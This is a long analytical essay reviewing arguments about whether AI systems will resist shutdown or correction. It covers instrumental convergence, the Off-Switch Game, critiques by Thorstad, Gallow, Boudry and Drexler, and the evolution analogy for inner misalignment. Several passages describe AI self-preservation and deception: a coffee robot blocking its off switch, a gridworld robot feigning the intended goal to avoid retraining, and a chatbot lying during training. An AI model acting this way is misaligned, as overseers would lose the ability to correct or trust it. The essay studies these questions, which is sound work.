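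Turner and colleagues offer the theorem partly as a reply to people such as Zador and LeCun, who suspect that fear of power-seeking machines comes from projecting human traits onto them. It succeeds as a reply because the proof doesn't depend on what humans or animals are like. However, the theorem is limited to perfect decision-makers in finite worlds, and it gives every reassignment of values equal weight, although some may be much more likely than others to occur in a real system. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

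### From possible goals to a trained system

An AI system's goals are not chosen at random. Thorstad (2026) illustrates this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options means that most reassignments of his values would favour a crime, but it makes him no more likely to commit one. Similarly, if training has made an AI system willing to shut down, that result need not have been luck.

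Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has five states in the small example, there are eight outcomes, and the best one lies in Dreamland five times in eight, so most agents would now choose to go there.

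A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Alternatively, the defender could say that any sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and value them about equally. That is surely right, but then the values are not independent draws, and the original count treated outcomes as interchangeable by assuming that they were.

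This objection weakens the counting argument much more than it weakens the coffee argument. The robot can't bring coffee by dreaming, because its goal concerns the world outside it. It avoids shutdown because shutdown would end its influence on that world. But this version of the argument applies only to agents with goals of that kind, and it doesn't establish how many AI systems will have them.

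Some researchers have tried to connect the theory to training. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends it from perfect decision-makers to learned behaviour. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár went further in 2023. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes their result, an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Training can determine how an agent values the outcomes it encountered but leave open how it values others, and the counting argument can still apply to those others.

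How far a system's goals could differ from the intended ones depends on how much training determines them. Thorstad discusses a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys and later, in a place full of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks a system that has learned from text on nearly every subject is much less likely to make such a mistake. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it understood the instruction better than the key collector understood its task. But it is weak evidence about what a system will do during a long task, because a system can describe the right action without taking it.

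Another criticism grants that goals are random but still finds little support for the argument. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown to us. Using decision theory, he finds that Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency toward survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

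Even the three leanings are modest. If Sia has ten options, a lean toward one of them means only that its probability is above one in ten. The right choice often depends entirely on what she wants. If she only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, any time she spends improving her mind or hoarding resources delays the milk. Still, shutdown normally takes away all of an agent's later choices, so Gallow's results somewhat support the idea that agents will tend to avoid it. His finding about desires also fits Bostrom's view that resistance to retraining has the firmer basis.

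Gallow and Thorstad both object to a step in Bostrom's statement of his thesis, from the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals to the claim that the agent will probably pursue it. Gallow says a billion dollars would help him reach his goals, but he won't try to make it because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad says he could use more money too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

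Suppose the coffee robot also counts defying its owner as a loss of 50, and has a 50% chance of success if it tries to block the switch. Trying is then worth 45 − 50, or −5, while accepting shutdown is still worth 20. The strong form of the prediction therefore depends on a further claim that counting possible goals can't establish, which is that developers will usually fail to give their systems an aversion this strong, or that the stakes will usually be large enough to outweigh it.

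Thorstad mainly argues against a stronger conclusion, that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Some of his objections apply only to that conclusion. For example, he objects that a system could avoid shutdown without wanting to take over the world, which is true but doesn't count against the prediction that it will avoid shutdown.

### When an agent should welcome the switch

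Under some conditions, an agent that pursues a goal and foresees a shutdown has a reason to allow it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell showed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives a person the chance to switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what the person wants but isn't sure what that is.

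Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows their own mind will let a good action go ahead and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person's decision contains information that it lacks. If U is the unknown value of the action and E stands for the expected value, the general result is:

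E[larger of U and 0] ≥ larger of E[U] and 0

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the two alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

This incentive weakens if people make mistakes or the robot becomes more certain. In the example, the robot should still wait for a person who makes the wrong choice up to 40% of the time. But if it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting for a person who never errs is worth 9.5. If the person errs more than 5% of the time, the robot does better by acting without asking. The calculation is the same when the robot's confidence is misplaced, which is when people would most want the switch to work.

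The robot must also care about what the person wants. A robot whose only goal is to get coffee would treat a hand reaching for the switch as an obstacle, since the person's wishes have no bearing on that goal. The game therefore shows that having a goal and planning for it don't by themselves produce resistance. Whether a system resists depends on what its goal is and how sure it is of what the goal requires. A system with inner misalignment might have the wrong goal and no doubt about what that goal requires.

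### Two meanings of "goal"

So far the argument has assumed that advanced AI systems will have goals in the relevant sense. Some critics think this assumption reintroduces the comparison with living things. The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, blames an accident of language. We use "goal" for the drives of evolved creatures, which come with a sense of self, persist across situations and aren't negotiable. We also use it for the targets of computer programs, which are narrow and context-dependent. On his view, the argument is persuasive because it relies on the evolved kind of goal, but it is then applied to programs.

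His best example, from his Human Progress essay, is a chess engine, which plans far ahead and relentlessly pursues checkmate. Yet no chess engine has resisted being unplugged when it was about to win, even though it can't deliver checkmate once it is off.

The example is a good one, but a defender of the argument would have predicted the same result. The engine's goal covers only positions on the board, it has no information about the plug, and its only possible actions are chess moves. Three of the four premises fail, so the engine has no reason to resist. The example shows that a system can plan impressively without meeting the other premises, contrary to what some popular versions of the argument suggest. An AI agent that reads a company's email, runs commands on its computers and works unattended for days comes much closer to meeting those premises.

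Boudry would keep such agents safe by giving them only conditional goals, to pursue while they are running and always subject to further instructions. He would also add a clause that sets the reward to zero if the agent resists shutdown. Developers have to instil goals by training, though, and this would be good advice only if they could write goals directly into a system. If they penalize the resistance they notice, the system might learn only to avoid resisting in ways they would notice.

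Boudry also ties having interests to natural selection. He argues that genes have a stake in the behaviour they produce because their future numbers depend on it, while nothing comparable depends on whether a deployed language model deceives someone. This may be a good account of interests, but it doesn't settle how AI systems will behave, because a system with no interests in this sense could still disable an off switch. Boudry accepts that the mere appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

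The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives a more developed version of the objection in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He also starts from the point that natural selection made survival basic to organisms. AI developers, by contrast, select parameters, architectures and training methods for how well they perform tasks, not for whether any individual system continues to exist.

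Many things that organisms need are optional for AI. People can build and copy a system that doesn't reproduce itself, run it for one task, and then discard it. A single product may combine dozens of models that run briefly and have no lasting identity. Copies of a system can share what each has learned, so experience can accumulate without a lasting individual. Drexler calls the usual result "responsive agency", in which systems apply their intelligence to a task when someone gives them one.

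He thinks people could organize even enormous projects this way. Some systems would draw up alternative plans, people would choose among them, other systems would carry out limited tasks, and still others would check the results. Stopping or changing course would be a normal step, so no system would have a plan of its own for people to interrupt.

Drexler says that the argument from goals applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to those that merely reason about them, and that many people forget this condition. He doesn't call the argument invalid, and when he revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*, he added an explicit statement that arguments for instrumental convergence are "correct given their conditions". Both versions list ways a system could come to meet those conditions, including reinforcement learning, designs that maintain a goal over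 time, and the pursuit of profit.

Because of these concessions, Drexler and his opponents disagree more about what people will build than about logic. He argues that the burden of proof favours him, since his opponents must show that all sufficiently capable AI will be dangerous, while he needs only one design that is capable and safe. This is a fair reply to the claim that resistance is inevitable. It is less reassuring as a forecast, because a safe design helps only if developers use it, and many are working hard to build autonomous agents.

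*Computers Don't Want*, a 2025 post on a blog about the theory of computation, makes the simpler argument against Yudkowsky and Soares that a computer only follows instructions, however complex the results, and that treating it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". One reader replied that human brains also seem to carry out computations, and humans have desires. The reply is convincing because a description of a machine's lowest level doesn't show which higher-level descriptions are accurate, just as a list of a brain's chemical reactions doesn't show that the person has no desires.

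### Persistence on long tasks

Soares disputes the claim that AI systems can be capable without wanting anything. He uses "want" in a behavioural sense: a system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Long real-world tasks involve unexpected setbacks, and a system that switched to a new target after each one would never finish. He concludes that any system that reliably finishes such tasks must want things in this sense. He adds that what it wants need not be what its makers intended. Such a system may treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

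The first part of this is hard to dispute, and it explains why the chess engine is a poor guide to more general agents. The last step is weaker, because working around obstacles to a task is different from resisting the person who set it. A builder renovating a kitchen will work around late deliveries, bad wiring and a burst pipe, but will stop if the client cancels the job. Similarly, a language model that works persistently toward one result can work just as persistently toward another when somebody changes its instructions.

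Whether AI systems will be like the builder depends on their training. If developers reward only finished tasks, and nobody ever interrupts a task during training, nothing teaches a system that an instruction to stop differs from an obstacle such as a burst pipe. If training includes many interruptions and rewards systems for accepting them, systems may learn the difference well. Researchers can't use the argument from goals to tell which lesson a particular system has learned, but they can find out by trying to shut it down in the middle of a task.

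Another reply defends describing AI systems in terms of what they want. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which governments slow down AI development. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind objected that it assumed advanced AI must come "packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own". In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group asked how else people are supposed to talk about AI behaviour. It said that people who build these systems constantly refer to the systems' motivations because it is "useful and predictive to take the intentional stance". The intentional stance, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

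The group also answered that it expects many AI systems with many different goals. Boudry thinks this misses the point, and he seems to be right. Krier was asking whether each system will have goals coherent enough for us to treat it as a single agent, which doesn't depend on how many systems there are.

The appeal to prediction is stronger, but an assumption that predicts well in one setting may fail in another. Anyone playing against a chess engine should assume that it wants to win, because that predicts its moves better than any other assumption a person could use. The same assumption also predicts that the engine will resist being unplugged, which it never does. Attributing drives to AI systems has proved useful for predicting how they carry out tasks. Showing that it also predicts how they respond to shutdown requires checking it against cases of shutdown.

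### What the biological comparisons can add

If the argument fails because AI systems hold their goals only as long as people want them to, the comparison with human rebellion can't repair it. Captives resisted because they wanted freedom whatever their captors wanted, and these AI systems would have no goals that persist against people's wishes. Competition among AI systems could still produce resistance, because its effect doesn't depend on the systems' own reasoning. Even Human Progress, which rejects the argument from goals, expects that many rounds of unsupervised selection would give AI systems a robust drive to preserve themselves.

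If the argument succeeds, it changes the starting odds, which human and animal examples couldn't do. Someone who had considered intelligence and evolved origin equally good explanations of resistance might now favour intelligence by three to one. In the earlier example, their estimate would then settle at 70% instead of 50%. Human rebels would illustrate a rule that we would accept without them, but they would still show how much resistance depends on how difficult or dangerous it is, as it did on the slave ships.

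Even if this argument succeeds, it only describes what a system with a lasting goal of its own would do. It doesn't show that training produces such goals, or that they will differ from the ones developers intend. Natural selection did produce creatures with lasting goals, and those goals differ from anything it selected for.

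## Human goals and genetic fitness: what the one known case shows

Among our ancestors, people who enjoyed sweet and fatty food got more calories, and people who enjoyed sex had more children. Enjoying status and company helped too, because respected people with allies found mates and kept their children alive. In those surroundings, someone who pursued these things would usually pass on plenty of genes without needing to care about genes.

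Then people changed their surroundings. Contraception let them have sex without children, and sweeteners such as sucralose gave them the taste of sugar without the calories. People adopted both, and hardly anyone objected that they did nothing for genetic fitness. So a process that selects for one thing can produce an intelligence that wants something else, and the difference may stay hidden until the intelligence has new options. The worry is that AI training could produce a similar mismatch.

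### The history of the comparison

The premise that people don't strive to spread their genes predates its use in arguments about AI. In the 1970s some supporters of sociobiology, which explains social behaviour by natural selection, held that they do. In a 1997 article for Discover, Pinker called this theory "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong" and pointed to contraception, vows of celibacy and the adoption of unrelated children. Evolutionary psychologists instead held that people have many separate drives, each of which tended to serve reproduction in the past. Pinker accepts the premise but also rejects the fear of domineering machines, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to the conclusion about AI.

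In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined agents that cared only about inclusive genetic fitness. Unlike people, they wouldn't bother with sex that involved birth control, and they would stop eating candy as soon as it harmed their chances of reproducing.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gave the idea its technical vocabulary. The paper calls a system an optimizer if the system searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that give a low error. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, the paper calls the training process the base optimizer and the network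 the mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". Inner misalignment occurs when the two have different objectives.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent might have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the two goals would lead it to different places. In the analogy with evolution, natural selection is the base optimizer, the human brain is the mesa-optimizer, and the arrival of contraception corresponds to the change in the colour of the doors.

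Hubinger and colleagues also explain why selection would produce such substitutes for fitness. A child that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child that dislikes pain avoids the injury without this reasoning. Early humans couldn't have done the reasoning anyway, because they had no way of knowing that DNA existed. In a footnote, however, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they don't expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

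Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), rests a much larger claim on the human case. He predicts that AI systems will become highly capable in areas far from their training, which he calls a "sharp left turn", and that the good behaviour they learned in training will then break down. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't reason about genetic fitness. Humans can, but they haven't made fitness their aim. Soares says they invented condoms instead, and will fight anyone who tries to take away their enjoyment of good food.

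Scott Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, calls the comparison with evolution the central metaphor of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025) describes two of its examples, sucralose and the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch. The book uses them to suggest that an AI system's preferences could be just as hard to foresee. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, adds the case of squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct. Their ancestors had to survive the winter long before they had brains that could plan for it, and selection could produce a blind urge to hide nuts much more easily than the ability to plan. Yudkowsky and Soares think that chatbots' habit of flattering users may be a similar urge, which developers reinforced by rewarding answers that users liked.

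Soares's prediction, unlike an existence proof, depends on the human case being typical and the departure from fitness being large. Critics dispute the description of the human case. Some deny that natural selection had any goal for humans to miss, and others say that humans achieved that goal.

### Whether natural selection had a goal

The writer Kaj Sotala argues that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, rather than a target selection aims at. He imagines breeding moths for pale colour, which depends on one gene with a pale and a dark variant. Each moth carries two copies of the gene. The breeder starts with 36 pale moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones, which together carry 120 copies of the pale variant and 80 of the dark one. All the pale moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones look light enough, so the breeder lets them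 reproduce. Each of these moths contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, which gives 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of the pale variant is 5,400 divided by 120, or 45, and that of the dark variant is 2,600 divided by 80, or 32.5.

The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the two fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeder's choices favoured it. If the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness. Sotala points out that the equations stay the same if birds do the choosing. Soot in English cities once made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later gave the advantage back to pale ones. The fitter variant spread in both periods, but selection favoured opposite traits. *Concepts of fitness and selection*, a paper comparing four definitions of fitness, supports Sotala's main point. It concludes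 that under all four, including inclusive fitness, we can understand fitness as a measure of the intensity of selection, which is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

Selection can leave a population worse at reproducing. In a textbook example that Sotala uses, some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. The trees spread until no bushes remain. They then shade one another and use so much energy growing wood that they produce less fruit than the bushes did.

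Sotala concludes that selection gave humans a mixture of particular desires, such as for sex, surviving children, status and art, and that modern people still have these desires and only weigh them differently. If that is right, human goals have lasted through an enormous change of circumstances, which is almost the opposite of what Soares concludes from the human case.

A published reply to Sotala accepts most of the biology but denies that it matters. It says the argument needs only drives that are abstract enough to leave the choice of action to reasoning. Curiosity once led people to find out which plants were edible, and it now leads them to launch rockets, which evolution never selected them to do. When people learn new facts or acquire new tools, the same drive can produce behaviour that their earlier behaviour would not have suggested. Soares separately argues that it would not be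 reassuring if natural selection were too incoherent to count as wanting anything, because a powerful AI system might find human wishes incoherent too and carry on regardless.

The reply is right that the argument still holds if evolution has no goal. A liking for sweetness spread because sweet food contained calories, and sucralose supplies the sweetness without them. To describe this, we only need to identify the effect that made the trait spread and note that the trait remains without it. Sotala agrees that new circumstances can push behaviour some unknown distance from what selection favoured, but he denies that human history shows a catastrophic departure happening by default. The remaining dispute is about how far people have moved from what selection favoured.

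### How far people have departed from fitness

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that humans have hardly moved away from genetic fitness in the way that matters. He measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. This is easy to believe, since there are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He says a true failure would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. If that happened often, we might expect to find ruins of cities built by earlier species, such as dinosaurs. Nobody has, but this is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because there would also be no ruins if hardly any species ever became intelligent enough to build cities.

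Cannell and Sotala both doubt that modern contraception differs much from what people did before. Cannell writes that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old, and Sotala notes that some hunter-gatherers limit their families by infanticide. One critic replied to Sotala that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because it comes after a pregnancy, which is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. This seems right, and it would explain why birth rates fall so much where modern contraception becomes available.

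In *A lot of people want kids*, also part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that sperm banks have to pay their donors. If men cared mainly about spreading their genes, they would pay the sperm banks. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people compete far harder for promotions and places at famous universities than for chances to spread their genes, and that most tyrants never used their power to have thousands of children. Soares has also asked whether readers would agree to die if something else then used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would gladly agree.

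In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery and prevents every illness. They expect that most parents would eventually want it for their children, which would show that parents love their children and not their children's genes. This is plausible but only a guess. The sperm bank example is better evidence because it concerns a choice that men already have.

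Cannell debated these points with a critic in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). He said that individuals' failure to reproduce is irrelevant, because selection works by trying many variants and in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals have offspring. The critic replied that it matters what the individuals were trying to do. A man who knows he could easily father many more children through a sperm bank but isn't interested has not failed at spreading his genes, because he never tried. The critic also argued that people developed technology for their own purposes and the population grew as a side effect, so the growth doesn't show what people want.

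The period matters as well as the measure. Since the beginning of farming, humanity has grown from a few million people to about eight billion. But the supplement reports that births per woman fell in every region between 1950 and 2023, and that the most industrialized regions went from three or four to two or fewer. A commenter on Cannell's essay gives the world average as 2.3, slightly above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable. By that figure, humans are still having enough children for the population to grow, but they soon won't be if the decline continues.

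If the world average settled at 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, eight billion people would have become about 280 million. Humans would still be very successful by Cannell's measure, with nearly a thousand people for every chimpanzee, even though they would have been failing by their rate of reproduction that whole time.

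The conclusion might change again over a longer period. Cannell argues that if people stopped having enough children, genes that make people want them would become more common. Culture could have a similar effect much sooner. Suppose 5% of people belong to communities that double in size every generation, while the rest of the population shrinks by a fifth each generation. The communities would be a majority by the fourth generation. This assumes that all the children stay and live as their parents did, which is unlikely, since many people leave such communities and birth rates within them can fall.

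Cannell and Soares answer different questions. Cannell asks whether the world humans made contains many copies of human genes, and it does. Soares asks whether humans are trying to bring that about, and almost none are. An agent's aims predict whether it will resist control better than its results do, so Soares's question is the better one for predicting what AI will do. But the mismatch he finds is only partial. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, so the other 78% had or wanted them. Most people want some children, though not as many as possible, and care a great deal about the ones they have.

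Yudkowsky and Soares reply that partial care would not be enough, because technology will keep widening the gap between what people like and what spreads their genes. Cannell refuses to count departures from genetic fitness that haven't happened yet, and calls it circular to use a predicted disaster as evidence that disasters are likely. The critic answers, correctly, that people's present intentions are already evidence. Those intentions show that people value other things more than their genes, but not how much genetic fitness would suffer as a result, or how badly human overseers would fare with an AI system whose goals had an equally partial mismatch with theirs.

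### From mismatched goals to resistance

Even if Soares is right about all of this, the human case shows an intelligence with unexpected goals, not one that resists control. Natural selection gives no orders and can't change what a living person wants, so a couple who use contraception aren't evading anyone's control. After Darwin published his theory in 1859, people could learn what process had shaped them, but they neither started obeying it nor rebelled against it. Selection does in a sense correct a population that has too few children, but it does so by changing who is born, which gives people nothing to resist.

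The critic in the debate with Cannell says he is "actively hoping and plotting" to end the era in which copies of DNA increase. This may be the closest anyone comes to rebelling against evolution, but he is still planning to pursue something else, and he has no opponent who might stop him.

Soares remarks that people will fight to keep their enjoyment of food. He imagines them resisting another person who wants to change what they like, so this is an example of human resistance to control, like the revolts of captives. It has the same weakness as evidence about AI. People have both goals and an evolved nature, so the example can't show whether goals alone would lead to resistance.

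Unlike natural selection, AI developers watch what a system does and can change it. If its goal differs from theirs, they have a reason to step in, which can lead to conflict. But a mismatch is neither sufficient nor necessary for the system to resist. Suppose the agent in the maze has learned to seek red things, but cares only about the maze it is in. It will go to the wrong place, but it won't resist being retrained afterward, because it doesn't care where it goes next time. A robot with exactly the goal its makers intended, on the other hand, might resist if they later changed their minds.

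Hubinger and colleagues list three further conditions that a mismatched system must meet before it would have a reason to deceive its developers to avoid correction. Its goal must extend beyond the next update to its weights. It must have some idea that training is selecting it by a certain standard, and of what that standard is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training will stop or because of its own actions.

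They illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. The developers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as many times as possible. It will run five times, and the developers will adjust it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they will change its goal, and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A twice, they will leave it alone, and it can go to B on the other three runs, so it does best by pretending to want A. A robot that cared only about the current run would go straight to B and be easy to catch. If the developers never stopped adjusting the robot, and it knew this and couldn't prevent it, pretending would gain it nothing.

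A robot that pretends in this way to avoid retraining is already resisting control. To resist shutdown openly, it would also need the means to resist and a good enough chance of success, as the robot fetching coffee did. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear when training would favour goals that last through changes to the system, though they think it could happen if good performance required planning across many tasks.

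Soares acknowledges that his argument needs a further premise. In his account, training first teaches a system to accept shutdown, but "the convergent instrumental incentive to survive the day" later overrides this habit. That premise is instrumental convergence, which needs its own defence. Alexander notes that the book mostly argues that AI would end up with the wrong goals, and he wonders whether that is the step most people doubt. He retells its story of Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users chatting that ends up preferring strange artificial conversations. The comparison with evolution can explain Mink's odd taste, but not why Mink lies about it during training and later crushes anyone in its way. Mink does those things because it plans ahead and knows what its makers would do if they found out.

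Evidence that people neglect their genes can raise the estimated chance of AI resistance only so far. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a capable AI system will have a mismatched goal, and a 30% chance that a system with such a goal will meet all the other conditions for resistance. The chance of resistance by this route is then 18%. If the examples of contraception and sucralose convinced this person that a mismatch was certain, the figure would rise to 30%, and more such evidence could not raise it further.

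## Whether the lesson of human evolution transfers to AI training

Contraception and sucralose show how natural selection turned out for one species. That outcome is evidence about AI only if training shapes a network's goals in much the way that selection shaped ours. Many people assume that it does. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, an introduction from November 2026, explains inner misalignment by pointing to "ourselves", since evolution optimized humans for leaving offspring but they act for pleasure, love and curiosity.

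*The Evolution Argument Sucks* describes the argument this way: natural selection is like the error measure in AI training, and humans don't want what natural selection favors, so AI systems won't want to minimize their error. The conclusion follows only if humans turned out this way because of something natural selection shares with AI training. If the cause was peculiar to natural selection, AI developers may have little to learn from the human case.

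### What each process can change

Natural selection can change only genes, and nothing that a brain learns during life gets back into them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, treat this as a critical difference from AI training in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They point out that a genome contains very little information compared with a brain, and a rough count supports them. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes, and some of that has to specify the rest of the body. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so selection can't set each one individually. It can make sweetness more rewarding or pain more unpleasant, but the brain has to learn the rest.

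Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly. Barnett and colleagues say that natural selection is more like training an algorithm that then trains a network. A network produced that indirectly could easily have habits its designer hadn't foreseen. In their view, we can learn very little from this about a network that people train directly, on data they know.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats the two processes as the same, because direct control of the weights removes one cause of mismatched goals. But controlling every weight is different from controlling a system's goals. In the maze where every door was red, gradient descent could adjust every weight in the agent and still couldn't favour going to doors over going to red things, because both goals earned the same score.

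Natural selection also uses much less information per step than gradient descent does. When a rabbit dies, the only information selection has used is how many descendants it left, which doesn't reveal which of its genes helped. One step of gradient descent on a network with a billion weights uses a billion numbers, one for each weight. Some researchers argue that the two processes are still mathematically close because, under simplifying assumptions, small random mutations followed by selection move a population, on average, in the same direction as gradient descent would. Others doubt that this simplified model describes real populations well. Even if it does, a step of selection changes the population's genomes without changing the connections in anyone's brain.

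The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* makes a similar point about feedback. Natural selection depends only on which genes spread. Many different sets of desires could have spread them, and accidents of the ancestral environment determined which ones people got. Developers can give an AI as much feedback as they like, and a language model learns from billions of examples of what should come next, which leaves far less room for accidents. However, developers lose part of this advantage when they train an agent on long tasks and score only the finished work, because a single score then covers thousands of actions.

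### Choosing the lessons and checking the results

Our ancestors learned from whatever surroundings they had, whereas AI developers choose the texts, tasks and scoring used in training and can add new examples when a system behaves badly.

AI developers can also aim at concepts that the system already has. Nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently, so selection could not have made people care about it. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when you can only shape the fuselage before takeoff and don't know where the airport is. Carlsmith observes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that language models have to learn early on what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty", because human writing is full of both. He thinks this makes such concepts more likely to shape the models' motivations. This isn't guaranteed, since a system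 can understand honesty without caring about it.

Natural selection and gradient descent both respond only to results so far, but the engineers who train AI can imagine situations that a system hasn't met and prepare it for them. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the most basic difference, because developers try to make systems that behave well in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas evolution had no goal of making creatures that would pursue fitness in them. AI systems may eventually supply some of the foresight. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, contrasts random mutations in DNA with the strongly directed changes that AI systems would make when designing their successors. This foresight helps people only if the goals of the AI systems designing their successors match people's own.

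Finally, developers can test a model in thousands of artificial situations before releasing it, study its internal workings to some extent, and retrain it. Barnett and colleagues credit this process with making OpenAI's language models much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They say the company didn't need a grand solution, because it released models, saw what went wrong, and fixed it. This is good evidence that repeating this process corrects the faults people notice.

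### Two ways to match the human case with AI

Some researchers reject the comparison between training and natural selection, and instead compare training to what happens to a person between birth and adulthood.

| Human case | If evolution corresponds to training | If a lifetime corresponds to training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers designing the learning method |
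| Genome | The network's weights | The code that runs the training |
| Learning during life | What the network works out while in use | Gradient descent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the network behaves in use | How the trained network behaves |

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, proposed the match in the right-hand column. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He argued that the usual comparison with evolution requires three things at once. An automatic search must find the intelligent system. The search must do the real design work, leaving people with no idea how the result operates. And the system must be able to think without the search still running, as a person can answer a question without waiting for further generations to evolve.

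Byrnes doubted that anyone would build general intelligence through an automatic search like evolution. People who wanted to build flying machines with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding thousands of designs and keeping the best flyers. He also argued that learning methods in particular come from human designers because they take a lot of computation to run and rest on a few simple principles. Automatic search is good at producing things that take little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as a program that recognizes trucks.

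Today's language models partly fit both columns. People invented gradient descent and the layout of the networks, as Byrnes would expect. But gradient descent found nearly everything the models do with that layout, people understand little of it, and the models can answer questions after their training has ended. Byrnes was predicting the design of a more human-like system that keeps learning as it thinks, so these models don't refute him. They do show that neither column is simply correct, and that anyone drawing a lesson from humans should check whether it holds under both.

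### How the match changes the prediction

The ice cream example does not transfer very well to AI training. If evolution corresponds to training, selection trained our ancestors on fruit, honey and meat. When ice cream appeared, people liked it better than anything they had evolved to eat. After training, an AI system might similarly develop a strong desire for something nobody foresaw.

Pope explains the taste for ice cream differently. Evolution built a brain circuit that responds to sugar and fat. When a child eats ice cream, the circuit fires, and the child's brain changes so that the child seeks out ice cream in future. So eating ice cream trains the child to like it. Pope concludes that AI developers shouldn't reward a system for doing things they don't want it to do. He adds that this isn't easy, partly because developers often use a learned model to assign rewards and don't know exactly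 what it will reward.

Pope extends this to human history as a whole. On his view, people in the Stone Age and people today are two sets of newly trained systems with different experiences, not one system that evolution trained in one place and tested in another. Two systems with different training usually differ more than one system does when its surroundings change, so our history exaggerates how unpredictable a single trained network will be.

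This works for ice cream but less well for contraception. A couple using contraception for the first time have never been rewarded for it. They want sex but not a baby, hear that a pill prevents pregnancy, and reason that they should use it. Goals they formed earlier in life lead them to a new action as soon as it becomes available. This happens within one lifetime, which is the part of the human case that Pope himself says resembles AI training.

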